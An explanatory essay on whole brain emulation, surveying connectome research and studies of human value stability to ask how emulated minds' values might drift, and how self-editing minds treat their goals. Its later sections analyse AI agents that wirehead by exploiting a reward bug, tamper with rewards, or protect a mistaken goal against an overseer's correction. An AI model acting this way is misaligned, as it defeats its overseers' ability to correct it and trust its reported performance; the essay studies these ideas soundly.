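# The values of emulated minds: how they could change, how they could be learned from human behaviour, and how such minds might deal with weaker human agents

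## What an emulated mind is, and what it would mean for its values to change

Whole brain emulation is the idea of scanning a particular brain and using the scan to build software detailed enough to behave as that brain would have. The running software is called an emulated mind, or emulation; the economist Robin Hanson calls it an "em". Nobody has emulated a human being, and nobody is close. The idea still interests people who worry about powerful artificial minds, because an emulation would be one and would start out with the values of the person whose brain was scanned, though those values might later change.

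*State of Brain Emulation* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025), a survey of the field, distinguishes an emulation from a simulation. A simulation matches a brain's outputs by any means that work, as a language model trained on somebody's diary might. An emulation matches them by reproducing the processes in the brain that cause them, at some chosen level of biological detail. The difference matters a lot for values, because a program that only reproduces what a person has already done may go wrong in unfamiliar situations, where an emulated mind would spend most of its life.

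### From a brain to a running program

In a laboratory animal, researchers begin by recording neurons while the animal is alive, usually with dyes or proteins that glow when a cell is active, because they will later need to know how the cells behave as well as how they connect. Then they preserve the dead brain chemically, cut it into sections tens of nanometres thick and photograph each section under an electron microscope. Software traces every neuron from section to section, and people correct its mistakes. The result is a connectome, a list of which neurons connect to which and through how many synapses.

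Chalmers (2014), in *Mind Uploading*, calls the human version of this procedure destructive uploading and reports that many people believe it would come first. He describes two alternatives. Tiny devices might replace neurons one at a time after learning to imitate them, or a future scanner might read a brain without harming it, though he did not expect such a scanner soon. Chalmers also asks whether the resulting program would be conscious (he thinks so) and whether it would be the same person (he is unsure). Both questions matter to anyone thinking of being scanned, but neither has to be settled before asking what the program would pursue.

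A connectome is not yet a program. As Mineault (2026), in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, points out, it gives the number of connections between two neurons but not how strong or how fast they are, nor the electrical properties of the cells. Modellers have to guess these or fit them to data. Minnick, Gonzalez-Ferrer and colleagues (2026), in *Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome*, used the simplest common recipe for a fruit fly, in which every neuron obeys the same equation:

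$$\tau_m \frac{dv}{dt} = v_0 - v + g$$

Here $v$ is the neuron's voltage, $v_0$ is its resting level of −52 millivolts, and $g$ is the input arriving from other neurons. The constant $\tau_m$ (20 milliseconds) sets how quickly the voltage returns to rest. When $v$ passes −45 millivolts, the neuron fires, resets and stays silent for 2.2 milliseconds. Each spike moves $g$ in the receiving neuron by 0.275 millivolts times the number of synapses between the two cells, upward if the sender is excitatory and downward if it is inhibitory. Neurons in this model differ only in their connections and in whether they are excitatory or inhibitory.

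The last step is to give the emulation a body, simulated or robotic. The modellers must decide which sensory neurons fire when a simulated antenna meets an odour, and how spikes in motor neurons move a leg. They can then test the result against recordings they held back, or against the behaviour of the original animal.

### Where the work stands in late 2026

The fruit fly is the most advanced case with a sizeable brain. In September 2026, Google Research's *A connectomics milestone* announced a map of a male fly's whole central nervous system, with over 166,000 neurons and 125 million connections, the largest brain map to date. The map took 44 person-years of labour, according to MRC LMB's *First complete connectome of male fly central nervous system*.

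Lifelike behaviour from a simulation run on such a map is weak evidence that the simulation copies the brain faithfully. In March 2026 the start-up Eon Systems made headlines with a virtual fly that walked to food, stopped to groom itself and ate, and its chief executive appeared to confirm that the company had uploaded a fly. The company's technical account, *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026), describes something more modest. A handful of neurons that carry commands from brain to body triggered and steered routines that could already produce walking and grooming. Carboncopies Foundation's *No, a Fruit Fly has not been uploaded* objected that a body like that can turn almost any signal into plausible behaviour. Tuthill's *The digital sphinx* (2026) strengthens the objection by showing that a worm's connectome, joined to a fly's body through a trained network, can produce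 highly realistic fly walking.

Minnick and colleagues did not use training. Their fly reached 95% of the odour sources in its arenas, against 18% when they shuffled the wiring while keeping each neuron's number of connections. Muñoz Arias (2026), in *The cyborg fly*, rebuilt the experiment and traced the success to a hand-written rule that turned the fly toward the odour. The network contributed one number, a "valence" that set how strongly the fly approached or avoided. The gap between real and shuffled wiring is therefore weaker evidence than it looks that the wiring does the navigating. The original experiments also support this. When Minnick and colleagues removed the mushroom body, the fly's centre for learning about smells, the fly found none of the three sources in a test arena. When they replaced the missing valence with a constant, it found all three in every run.

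In his own tests on maps of two whole fly nervous systems, one female and one male, Muñoz Arias got the proboscis to extend toward sugar and the leg joints to resist a push without engineered help, but the simulated flies could not stand up or coordinate their six legs. Hunger, hormones and learning, which are about the closest things a fly has to values, are largely missing from Eon's fly too.

Emulating a mouse is much further off. A mouse brain has about 70 million neurons. Zanichelli and colleagues report that, as of September 2025, the largest densely mapped piece was a cubic millimetre of visual cortex with about 120,000 neurons. SciTechDaily's *Scientists Built a Digital Mouse Brain and It’s Wildly Realistic* describes a simulation of the whole mouse cortex, nearly ten million neurons, on the supercomputer Fugaku. Its builders used databases of cell types and connections, so it models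 mouse cortex in general rather than the cortex of any one mouse. The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly* reports that Eon plans to emulate a mouse within two years, which seems very optimistic given what its fly emulation lacks.

The largest piece of human brain mapped at the level of synapses is about a cubic millimetre, or 0.00007% of the whole. People had fully checked 104 of its roughly 16,000 neurons. Computing power is a smaller obstacle than mapping. *CerebroSim* (2026) cites a simulation of 86 billion neurons, the number in a human brain, on 14,012 graphics processors. Zanichelli and colleagues class such simulations as feasibility tests, since nobody has the data to make them resemble a particular person.

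News stories about "digital twins" usually describe simulations rather than emulated minds. The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026) describes a plan to train a model of the human brain on data that scientists will collect over five years, and notes doubts about its feasibility. IT之家's *Claude Opus 5 接入活体小鼠脑电信号，三晚构建出数字孪生体*, a Chinese news report from December 2026, covers a start-up that let an AI model present pictures and sounds to one live mouse for three nights, predict each response and correct itself. Its predictions improved, but it still had difficulty with new kinds of stimulus, as one would expect of a simulation.

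No one knows how long a human emulation might take. In Asimov Press' *Building Brains on a Computer*, a co-author of the 2025 survey estimates that it will probably take a few decades. The essay also describes a path to mapping a whole mouse brain in about five years for $100 million, whereas a 2023 estimate put the cost of the human proofreading alone at $7 billion or more.

### What software can do that a brain cannot

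If whole brain emulation worked, a mind would be a file. Anna Salamon discussed the consequences in *Whole Brain Emulation, as a platform for creating safe AGI*, a talk on joint work with Carl Shulman. The file could be copied as quickly as any other software, onto as many machines as were available, and the emulation could be run at different speeds. Subjective time, the time an emulation experiences, is calendar time multiplied by the emulation's speed relative to a brain. A group with a four-year lead and emulations running a thousand times faster than a brain would therefore have four thousand years of subjective time to think.

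Because an emulation is a file, its owner can also save it when it is in a good state and restart it from that point whenever the later version disappoints.

The fourth ability, editing, is the least understood. Salamon compared the brain to "spaghetti code", meaning a program so tangled that nobody can safely alter one part. She thought people could still make progress by trying variations and copying whichever worked, but she warned that edited brains could quickly become inhuman. In a crude early example of editing, Minnick and colleagues let an artificial punishment signal weaken 8,377 connections in the fly's mushroom body, and the valence of the odour fell from 1.41 to −0.33. Every fly had reached the source before the change, but none of 20 did afterwards. Nobody knows which connections to weaken to do the same to a person's loyalty to a friend, or whether any tidy set exists.

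### Values, and what counts as a change in them

Suppose a night nurse has been scanned and is now running as an emulation. She cares that her patients do not suffer, whichever ward they are on and whether or not she is paid. This is a value, something a mind cares about for its own sake and across many situations. She would also rather give drug A than drug B, because she believes A hurts less. This is a preference, a ranking of particular options that depends on her beliefs as well as her values. If she saw a trial in which B hurt less, her preference would reverse without any change in her values.

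A utility function represents preferences as numerical scores, for instance 10 for A and 4 for B. Machine learning researchers usually call this reward. Value drift is a change in values over time, whether or not anyone wanted it. The nurse's values would have drifted if, after a subjective century of night shifts, she cared only whether the charts were complete, or if she had become kinder.

The last pair of terms, principal and agent, comes from economics. A principal wants work done, and the agent who does it may have other aims and private information. For example, a hospital wants a nurse to check every bed at three in the morning, but it may not know whether she did.

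A change in an emulation's values can mean several things. An emulated nurse's values may change over a long life. Or two identical copies of her may develop different values. If one goes to work in a hospice and the other in an insurer's claims office, after some years they may disagree about what a patient is owed.

A population's values can change even if no mind in it changes. Say a workforce has 100 copies of the nurse and 100 of a colleague who cares mainly about finishing early. If employers find the colleague cheaper and order 900 more copies of him, his clan (all the copies descended from one scanned person) goes from 50% of the workforce to 91%. Interviewing the original 200 minds before and after would show no change in any of them. Restoring old copies of the nurse would not help, since she hasn't changed.

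### "Not a stable state"

Salamon's case for emulation starts by comparing it with artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine with the full range of human abilities that people design rather than copy from a human mind. She argued that the space of possible values is far larger than the range found among animals, and that most ways of reshaping the world on a grand scale would kill us, so designing a powerful mind that leaves people alone is like threading a needle. An emulation doesn't need to be designed this way because it copies a person. "They have our values," she said, over a slide of marching soldiers. The slide is a fair caveat, since an emulation inherits the values of the person scanned, and many human values are harmful to other people.

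Yet she said whole brain emulation "is not a stable state". Her first reason is that if human researchers can design AGI, emulated researchers can do it faster, so a world with emulations soon becomes a world with AGI, unless research stops for good. Her other reasons concern values. People could edit emulations, or restore saved ones to keep their goals convenient. A single clan could take over through trade or hacking. Drawing on an essay by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, she also said that employers in a long competition might learn to build job skills without the rest of the personality that has always come with them.

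The talk is a sketch and includes no estimate of how fast any of this would happen. The first reason is compatible with the others, because even if AGI arrives within months, emulated minds could have time for their values to drift. Three calendar months at a thousand times human speed is 250 subjective years, and people change in much less than that.

Salamon still thought emulation would probably improve humanity's chances. She was least sure that it could come first, because better hardware, brain imaging and computational neuroscience would also speed up brain-like AI. The Asimov Press essay expresses similar doubts. Its author took up the subject hoping that copying thought and behaviour from brains would make AI share human values, but is now less certain because AI is advancing so fast.

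The talk raises three questions: whether an emulation's values last, whether anyone else can find out what they are, and what protects ordinary humans if the answer to both is no. AI Impacts' *List of multipolar research projects*, which came out of a 2015 workshop on futures with many competing AIs, already included parts of the first and third. The participants wanted to know how far the values common at the start would persist under competition, what economists' work on principals and agents implies, and whether people could keep their investments while aeons of subjective time passed for faster minds.

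The answers depend on one another. If an emulation's values stayed the same, choosing carefully whom to scan would be enough. If they drifted but others could read them, people would at least have warning. If they drifted without anyone noticing, people would have to rely for protection on incentives and controls that work whatever the emulation wants.

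## How values shift through copying errors, new bodies and long lives

Even if nobody edits her, the emulated nurse might differ from the original on her first day, because the scan missed something that her kindness depended on. A connectome records wiring, but motivation also depends on chemicals that reach many cells at once. Neuromodulators such as dopamine and serotonin change how strongly large groups of neurons respond to input. Hormones link the brain to the rest of the body. A fall in leptin, which fat tissue releases, makes a person hungry, and the adrenal glands release more cortisol under stress. These chemicals can change what someone pursues while the wiring stays much the same. Some people with Parkinson's disease start gambling compulsively when they take drugs that imitate dopamine, and often stop when doctors lower the dose.

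Zanichelli and colleagues report that electron microscopes capture very little of the relevant molecular detail, such as which receptors a synapse has, and that most brain models leave out neuromodulation. An emulation would also need a substitute for the body's responses to the brain, so that a simulated fright produces simulated hormones. Nobody knows how much of this a faithful emulation requires.

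Linssen and Koene (2025), in *Functional Tests Guide Complex "Fidelity" Tradeoffs in Whole-Brain Emulation*, assume that emulation will work and ask what could go wrong. Software that traces neurons can miss synapses, as proofreaders found in a fly larva's connectome. Since memories probably depend on synapses, an emulation could wake up with something like amnesia. Subtler chemical errors could matter too. For example, the enzyme COMT breaks down dopamine in the front of the brain, and people with a common variant of its gene tend to have better working memory. The simulation can also introduce errors. It advances the brain in small time steps, and if the steps are too large, neurons start firing in sync for no biological reason. None of these examples is directly about values, but errors that can damage memory would probably sometimes change values too.

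### How much error a mind can absorb

Small copying errors might not matter, because brains have spare capacity and can rewire themselves. People lose neurons for decades, recover from small strokes and go through fevers and hangovers, and they usually still love the same people afterwards. The objection is that evolution selected only for robustness against problems animals actually faced, such as injury, ageing or a change of hunting ground. A copying error could make every dopamine receptor in the brain 5% too sensitive, which has never happened to any animal.

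The objection is most convincing for errors that go the same way everywhere. If the software misses one synapse in a hundred at random, the losses are spread over many circuits and may largely average out. That wouldn't happen if the modellers got a constant wrong for a whole class of cells, and the gambling patients suggest that the result could be a person with new pursuits and an intact memory. Living brains have some protection against this, since receptors often become less sensitive when a chemical stays high for a long time. An emulation would have that protection only if its modellers had included it.

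### Testing the copy against the original

Linssen and Koene propose to catch such errors by giving the person a set of tests before the scan and the emulation the same tests afterwards, because they define fidelity as how closely the emulation's behaviour matches the original person's. Some tests compare patterns of neural spikes, such as the intervals between them. Others are standard psychological tests, such as naming the ink colour when the word "red" is printed in green, sorting cards by a rule that keeps changing, or recalling private memories. The emulation should match the person's results rather than score highly, so the emulation of a dyslexic person should be dyslexic too.

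Most of the tests Linssen and Koene list measure ability. An emulated nurse could keep her memory, her vocabulary and her skill with a drip, but care less whether her patients suffer. They mention tests of social understanding and prosocial behaviour, but a set of tests meant to protect values would need many more of these. It could also include ratings of her values by people who knew her. According to *Rank-Order Consistency and Profile Stability of Self- and Informant-Reports of Personal Values*, other people's reports of someone's values are at least as stable over three years as the person's own. A sister's ratings before and after the scan might therefore reveal a change that the emulation couldn't see in herself.

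Linssen and Koene also expect personality, needs, desires and goals to shift as a natural result of leaving a biological body. They suggest testing right after the upload, before new experiences confuse the comparison. This seems sensible, but such an early test would miss some faults. If the modellers got a learning rule slightly wrong, the emulation could pass at first, and her values could then drift over the following months as she learned. Later tests might catch the change, but by then it would be hard to tell whether it came from the faulty rule or from the ordinary effects of experience.

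There are no data on how far a new body would change someone's values. Some of the change would probably be in preferences only. An emulated nurse who never tires has no reason to want a break at four in the morning, and she can lose that wish without caring any less about her patients. It would be more worrying if her sympathy depended on having backache and nausea herself from time to time, and faded once she stopped having them. (A simulated body could include backache, though her employer might not want to pay for it.)

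### What decades do to people

Even if the copy is perfect, the emulation goes on living, and people's values change as they live. Psychologists often measure values with questionnaires based on Shalom Schwartz's theory, which sorts values into ten types, including benevolence (care for the people close to you), power, security and self-direction. They give the same people a questionnaire years apart and correlate the two sets of scores. A correlation of 1 means that everyone kept their place relative to everyone else, and 0 means that the first score does not help predict the second.

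*Stability and change of basic personal values in early adulthood* (Vecchione, Schwartz and colleagues, 2016) followed 270 people aged 20 to 28. Correlations between their earlier and later values averaged 0.69 over the first four years and 0.77 over the next four. *Values Stability and Change in Adulthood* (Milfont, Milojev and Sibley, 2016) surveyed 3,962 New Zealanders aged 25 to 75 over three years. Their values were highly stable, but the stability of women's conservation values (security, conformity and tradition) peaked at age 50 and then fell.

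*Individual and generational value change in an adult population* (Leijen, van Herk and Bardi, 2022) covers a longer period, using seven surveys over 12 years of 1,599 Dutch people aged 16 to 84 at the start. The average correlation was 0.53 between consecutive surveys, typically about two years apart, and 0.44 across the 12 years.

Most of the shortfall in the Dutch figures is probably noise, because people answer a questionnaire a little differently each time. If real change had lowered the correlation to 0.53 in two years, the same rate of change would have lowered it to about 0.02 after twelve. The drop from 0.53 to 0.44 over the last ten years is a better guide to real change. If the noise and the rate of change stayed constant, the correlation kept 83% of its value over those ten years, or about 98% a year.

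Research on personality traits, which goes back further, gives a similar number. Replication Index's *The hierarchy of consistency revisited* (2019), a post on the psychologist Ulrich Schimmack's blog, reports that James Conley estimated in 1984 that traits have a yearly stability of 0.98 after correcting for noise. Schimmack applied a similar correction to an American survey with three waves about ten years apart. For extraversion, the correlations were 0.87 and 0.90 across the two ten-year gaps. Real change alone would have produced a correlation of 0.87 × 0.90 = 0.78 across the full 20 years, but the actual correlation was 0.85, so some of the apparent change in each decade was noise. His estimates of yearly stability were above 0.99. Conley replied under the post that giving people the same questionnaire each time had probably inflated these estimates.

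These correlations don't measure changes that everyone shares, since people can all shift in the same direction and keep their ranks. Smallenbroek, Stanciu and colleagues (2023), in *Are values stable throughout adulthood?*, looked for such changes in 1,209 German peace activists over 18 years and in a sample of 19,566 from the general population over 26 years. As people aged, they cared more about the welfare of others and about order and tradition, and less about success and power. Every group of values changed up to about the age of 40.

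Some of a person's values also last better than others. *A Fundamental Difference in the Nature of Personal Values and Personality Traits* (Lake, Bardi and colleagues, 2024) compared the answers of 2,875 Australians two years apart and found that more important values tended to be more stable. The nurse's concern about suffering should therefore outlast her mild interest in travel. But the study covered only two years, which is very short compared with the life a fast emulation could live.

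### A month at a thousand times human speed

An emulation that runs at 1,000 times human speed lives through about 83 subjective years in one calendar month. Suppose that scores on some value have a true yearly correlation of 0.98, and that change keeps accumulating at the same rate. After the month, the correlation with the original scores is

$$0.98^{83} \approx 0.19$$

But perhaps part of the score never changes. If a share $p$ of the variation between people is permanent and the rest decays by a factor $s$ each year, the correlation after $t$ years is

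$$r(t) = p + (1-p)\,s^t$$

With half permanent and the other half decaying at 0.98, this gives 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.19, or about 0.59.

Suppose two emulations are picked at random, and one starts out more benevolent than the other. If scores follow a bell curve, the chance that she is still the more benevolent one after the month is about 56% in the first case and 70% in the second. After three months, or 250 subjective years, the correlation has fallen below 0.01 in the first case and is still about 0.50 in the second. Small errors in the yearly figure also change the result. If it is 0.99 instead of 0.98, and no part of the trait is permanent, the correlation after a month is 0.43.

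After a year the two curves are at 0.98 and 0.99, a gap too small for a noisy questionnaire to detect. Longer studies only partly solve this, because researchers can fit either kind of curve by adjusting the rate of decay. *Patterns of Continuity* (Fraley and Roberts, 2005) illustrates the problem with correlations for adult personality traits. One curve through the data eventually falls to zero, and another levels off at about 0.55.

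Some evidence suggests that much of the variation in personality is permanent. Anusic and Schimmack (2016), in *Stability and Change of Personality Traits, Self-Esteem, and Well-Being*, attribute 83% of the reliable variation in personality traits to stable influences. If those influences lasted forever, the correlation between people's trait scores at two times, corrected for measurement error, would never fall below 0.83. But a later post by Schimmack reports evidence against this model, which predicts about equal correlations after 10 and 20 years. In the American survey, the correlations were lower after 20 years than after 10.

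Older studies point towards more decay. Harris, Brett and colleagues (2016), in *Personality Stability From Age 14 to Age 77 Years*, cite a study of Harvard graduates assessed at about 22 and again at about 67, in which the correlations for three traits ranged from 0.19 to 0.38. Over 45 years the fully decaying curve predicts a correlation of 0.40 before noise and the half-permanent curve predicts 0.70, so the graduates' results look closer to full decay. This is weak evidence, since people change faster in their early twenties than later, and any difference in how researchers measured the traits at the two ages would lower the correlations further.

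Human lives are too short to settle the matter. An 80-year interval would require someone first tested at 20 to be tested again at 100, and very few people live that long. Harris and colleagues followed up 1,208 Scots whose teachers had rated them at about 14, and 174 took part 63 years later, at 77. Simple correlations showed no significant stability in any of six characteristics, though a more complex model found that steadiness of mood was somewhat stable. However, the second ratings came from the participants and their acquaintances instead of teachers, and those who took part had been brighter and more dependable children than average. *Sixteen going on sixty six* (Damian, Spengler and colleagues, 2019) avoided the change of raters by comparing people's own reports 50 years apart, but the fast emulation would live through 50 years in less than three weeks. For values, the 26-year German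 panel is among the longest records.

It is also unclear whether an emulation would have the same permanent part as a person. In people, genes are an obvious candidate for that part. An emulation may have no working genes, but it would have constants that the software never updates, such as the sensitivity of a type of neuron, and these might keep temperament stable in much the same way. A marriage, a home town or old friends can also keep people as they are, and an emulation might lose all of them at once.

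### Whether old minds stop changing

In *The Age of Em*, Hanson (2016) expects minds to become less flexible with subjective age. He reasons that brains, like other complex adaptive systems, grow rigid as they adapt to particular environments. Within a few subjective centuries, an emulation could no longer compete with younger ones and would have to retire. He expects most working emulations to be subjectively 50 or older and, like older people today, to be calmer, more trusting and less inclined to lie or commit crimes.

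If Hanson is right, the decay in the example above should slow with age. The human evidence is mixed. Roberts and DelVecchio (2000), in *The rank-order consistency of personality traits from childhood to old age*, found that correlations between trait measurements about seven years apart rose from 0.54 in the college years to 0.74 between the ages of 50 and 70, which fits his claim. But Bleidorn and colleagues (2022), in *Personality Stability and Change*, pooled 189 newer samples with 178,503 people and found little increase in stability after age 25. Seifert, Rohrer and colleagues (2022), in *The Development of the Rank-Order Stability of the Big Five*, found that stability rises until midlife and then falls again. The late fall might come from illness and failing bodies, which an emulation could avoid, or from something in the mind that the emulation would inherit.

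Rigidity would preserve whatever values the emulation had when she became rigid. If that happened at a subjective age of 200, she might hold firmly to values that the woman who was scanned would not have recognised.

### How copies grow apart

The decay calculation also gives a rough estimate of how fast the values of two copies would diverge. Suppose a company scans a thousand people and runs two copies of each in unrelated jobs. If each copy's scores correlate with the original's at $0.98^t$ after $t$ subjective years, and the two copies change independently, their scores correlate with each other at $0.98^{2t}$. After 20 subjective years, which take about a week at 1,000 times human speed, a copy's correlation is 0.67 with the original but only 0.45 with the other copy. If half of the score is permanent, these correlations are 0.83 and 0.72.

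Real copies might diverge less than this, because some changes in a person may come from internal traits that both copies would share, such as a tendency to mellow early.

People also tend to seek out surroundings that suit their existing values, which slows change. Smallenbroek and colleagues describe a study of English police trainees before training and nine months later, which suggested that people develop a value further if it is already important to them. Two copies of the nurse who were free to choose would probably both choose the ward. They lose this protection against change if their employer assigns one to the hospice and the other to the claims office.

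The direction of the split may be easier to predict than its size. *The structure of intraindividual value change* uses four longitudinal studies to show that when one value becomes more important to someone, compatible values rise slightly and conflicting ones fall. In Schwartz's scheme, achievement and power conflict with benevolence and with universalism, which is concern for all people and nature. If the claims office teaches one copy to care more about beating her targets, she will probably care a little less about the claimants.

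## Whether a mind that can edit itself would keep its values

An emulation with access to its own file could counter unwanted drift in its values. It could also rewrite them on purpose, but a well-known argument predicts that it wouldn't. In *The Basic AI Drives*, Omohundro (2008) argued that any sufficiently advanced AI would tend to protect its goals unless its designers explicitly counteracted that tendency.

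Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about AI risk, illustrates the idea with Gandhi. Someone offers Gandhi a pill that would make him want to kill people. He might be perfectly happy as a murderer, but he isn't trying to be happy when he makes the choice. He refuses because he doesn't want people killed, and he knows that he would kill people if he took the pill.

Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, calls this goal-content integrity. It applies only to final goals, meaning values rather than preferences, so the nurse would still switch from drug A to drug B when the evidence changed. Bostrom thinks software might care more about keeping its goals than about surviving, because a program that can copy itself loses little when one copy stops, as long as something keeps pursuing the same goals.

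Suppose the emulated nurse expects to spare 1,000 patients a bad night over the next year. A colleague offers her an edit that would make her love tidy charts instead, after which she would spare only 600. The edit would leave 400 more patients with a bad night, and her present values give no weight to the pleasure she would take in the charts. By those values, she should accept only if the edit also brought something she already cares about, such as a donation that spared more than 400 bad nights elsewhere.

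So the argument allows exceptions when an agent can better achieve its goal by changing it. *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (2021) describes a machine that wants only paperclips. A more powerful AI kidnaps it and orders it to care about ecosystems instead. If obeying would lead to more paperclips than refusing, the machine should obey. Bostrom writes that an agent might adopt keeping its promises as a final goal, and let others verify this, because nobody would trade with it otherwise. It might also delete a goal that takes up a lot of memory and will almost never affect a decision.

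### Three agents and a chess game

The argument holds only for a mind that judges an edit by its present goals and can foresee the edit's effects. Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, worked out what happens when one of these conditions fails. In their model, an agent chooses at each step both an ordinary action and the utility function it will have at the next step. It can keep its current utility function or switch to any other.

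They compare three agents, which score an action as follows:

$$\text{Hedonistic:}\quad Q = \mathbb{E}\left[u_{t+1} + \gamma V^{\pi}\right]$$

$$\text{Ignorant:}\quad Q = \mathbb{E}\left[u_t + \gamma V_t^{\pi}\right]$$

$$\text{Realistic:}\quad Q = \mathbb{E}\left[u_t + \gamma V_t^{\pi_{t+1}}\right]$$

Here $Q$ is the score of the action, and $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over the possible outcomes. The agent's present utility function is $u_t$, and its utility function after the action is $u_{t+1}$. $V$ is the score of everything that comes later, and $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, makes later steps count for less. The agent's policy, $\pi$, is its rule for choosing actions.

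The hedonistic agent scores each future moment by the utility function it will have then. The ignorant and realistic agents both use their current utility function. The ignorant agent assumes it will keep acting as it does now, whatever edits it makes, while the realistic agent predicts its later actions from $\pi_{t+1}$, the policy it will have after the edit.

Everitt and colleagues give the example of an agent that plays chess by typing moves into a text interface and earns a reward between 0 and 1 at each step. Because of a bug in the interface, typing a certain command changes the agent's utility function to one that always returns 1.

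To see how the agents differ, suppose that $\gamma$ is 0.9, that an agent trying to win earns 0.5 per move on average, and that an agent that has stopped caring earns 0.1. Suppose also that typing the command doesn't use up a move. The scores are then:

| Agent | Keeps its goal | Types the command |
|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | 5 | 10 |
| Ignorant | 5 | 5 |
| Realistic | 5 | 1.4 |

The hedonistic agent types the command because it expects to be perfectly satisfied from then on. Everitt and colleagues prove that no other plan can score higher for such an agent, and they warn that it might afterwards care only about surviving to enjoy its score. The ignorant agent expects to play just as well after the edit, so it has no preference and might ruin itself by accident. Only the realistic agent both foresees that its later self would play badly and cares about that.

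The proof for the realistic agent goes one step at a time. Suppose the agent considers a policy that would do worse than its current policy, by its original utility function, after even one possible response from the world. Every response has some chance of occurring, so the new policy has lower expected utility and the agent will not choose it. The same reasoning applies at every later step. The agent can still make harmless edits, such as one that speeds up its calculations.

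Everitt and colleagues call the realistic agent's good performance "nearly tautological", and the theorem leaves a lot out. It doesn't rule out the agent reprogramming the chessboard to report wins, because that changes the agent's evidence, not its utility function. It also assumes that the agent knows what each edit will do, and anyone editing an emulated brain would be far from knowing that. If the original utility function was a mistake, the realistic agent will protect it, even from an overseer who wants to correct it.

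*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) treats something like the ignorant agent's indifference as a possible design. Under certain assumptions, an agent that ignores future changes to its reward function has no incentive to influence them. Its users can correct it more easily, but it won't protect its goals from accidental changes.

People behave like all three agents at different times. The hedonistic pattern is probably the most dangerous for an emulated nurse. After a terrible month on the ward, she might want an edit that stops other people's pain from upsetting her. She would feel better at once, and by her new standards nothing would be wrong. Before accepting the edit, a realistic nurse would ask how often she would still get up at three in the morning to check on someone afterwards.

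### Whether dropping a goal is irrational

In *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, Southan, Ward and Semler (2025) deny that a rational mind has to protect its goals. They separate means-rationality, which is taking suitable means to your ends, from ends-rationality, which is choosing your ends for good reasons. Bostrom's argument can rely only on means-rationality, because it is supposed to cover minds with almost any ends.

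In one of their examples, slightly simplified, Marian wants to paint a wall blue, which takes two days. She knows that she will lose the goal overnight unless she presses a "goal preserve" button, and she doesn't press it. On the first day she wants a blue wall and paints. On the second day she leaves the wall unfinished, but she no longer wants it blue. So there is apparently no moment at which she fails to pursue a goal she has.

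In the online discussion of *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, a critic answers that Marian makes her mistake when she decides not to press the button, because she still wants the wall to be blue and knows that it won't be unless she keeps wanting it. Southan and his co-authors anticipate this objection and reply that means-rationality allows you to set yourself up to fail at a goal you will no longer have when you fail.

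The critic seems to be right. Suppose a man wants his children to be provided for after he dies, but he never makes a will. He has planned badly because he skipped a necessary step while he still had that goal, even though he will have no goals by the time the money goes to the wrong person.

But the timing argument does apply to some goals. The nurse may plan to visit Lisbon only because she expects to enjoy it. If she stopped wanting to go, she would lose nothing by staying at home, so she has no reason to press a button to preserve the wish. Her concern for patients is different, because she wants next year's patients not to suffer whether or not she still cares by then. An emulation could sensibly let many of her tastes lapse while closely guarding a few values.

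The disagreement is also narrower than it looks. Southan accepts in the discussion that keeping a goal is usually instrumentally rational, and claims only that dropping it is not irrational. Sharadin notes in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* that on almost everyone's view you have an instrumental reason to do something if it promotes one of your goals. Such a reason need not be decisive. For predicting what a mind will do, the fact that it usually has such a reason matters more than whether ignoring it counts as irrational.

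Southan also finds it plausible that an AI that cares about things as people do would protect its goals. He is criticising an argument meant to hold even for a superintelligence with nothing human about it. An emulation would presumably care about things as people do, so his criticism is weaker when applied to emulations.

### People who want to want something else

A bigger problem for the prediction is that people don't have a fixed utility function to protect. Omohundro expected self-improving systems to be driven to clarify their goals and represent them as a utility function. A common argument for this is that a mind that doesn't maximise expected utility can be led to accept a series of trades that together guarantee a loss, and that a capable mind would fix this weakness. Bales argues in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation* that this reasoning fails. If he is right, an emulated nurse might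 remain as inconsistent as she was before emulation, however clever she became.

People also often want to change. A smoker may wish he didn't want cigarettes, and the nurse may wish she had more patience with rude relatives. Bostrom lists this as another exception to goal-content integrity, since an agent can have a final goal about its own goals, such as becoming more compassionate. He adds that people often seem happy to let their values drift, perhaps because they don't know exactly what those values are.

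Judging an edit by present values therefore doesn't always lead to a refusal. If the nurse values patience, she has reason to accept the edit. This makes self-editing less predictable than the Gandhi example suggests, because the outcome depends on which of her values she consults and how well she understands them. A woman who froze her values at 20 would avoid becoming cruel, but she would also miss much of what she might have learned from having children, nursing a dying parent or being wrong a few times.

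It also matters when she decides. *Why assume AGIs will optimize for fixed goals* includes the example of Alice, who turns into a werewolf at every full moon and then has very different goals. The human Alice would like to chain up the werewolf, cure it or brainwash it. Or the two could agree to merge into one mind with a compromise between their goals, which might suit both better than undoing each other's work every month. Ordinary people are a little like this when they are angry or drunk, but the next day they have more or less the same brain and regret what they did. An emulation that could edit herself while furious with a patient might remove the values that would have made her regret it.

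### A hundred small pills

Scott Alexander's *Schelling fences on slippery slopes* changes the offer to Gandhi so that each pill reduces his reluctance to murder by only 1% and comes with $1 million. Gandhi takes one, since a man with 99% of his pacifism is very unlikely to kill anybody and the money could save lives. He might then take four more, because he thinks 95% is the lowest level at which he can be sure of keeping to his ideals.

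But the Gandhi who decides about the sixth pill is at 95%, and he cares slightly less about pacifism than the original did. Suppose every version of Gandhi is comfortable with dropping five points but no more. Gandhi at 95% goes to 90%, Gandhi at 90% goes to 85%, and after 100 pills he has $100 million and no reluctance left, though no version of him accepted a change it considered large.

This defeats the argument for goal preservation only if the mind looks just a few pills ahead. The realistic agent in Everitt and colleagues' model would predict what Gandhi at 95% will do when someone offers him the sixth pill. It would see that taking the first pill might eventually lead to losing all of its pacifism, and would refuse unless something would stop it later. Alexander suggests that Gandhi could first give his most valuable possessions to a friend, who would destroy them if he took more than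 five pills. Without such an arrangement, an oath to stop at 95% might not hold, because Gandhi at 95% would rather swear a new oath to stop at 90%.

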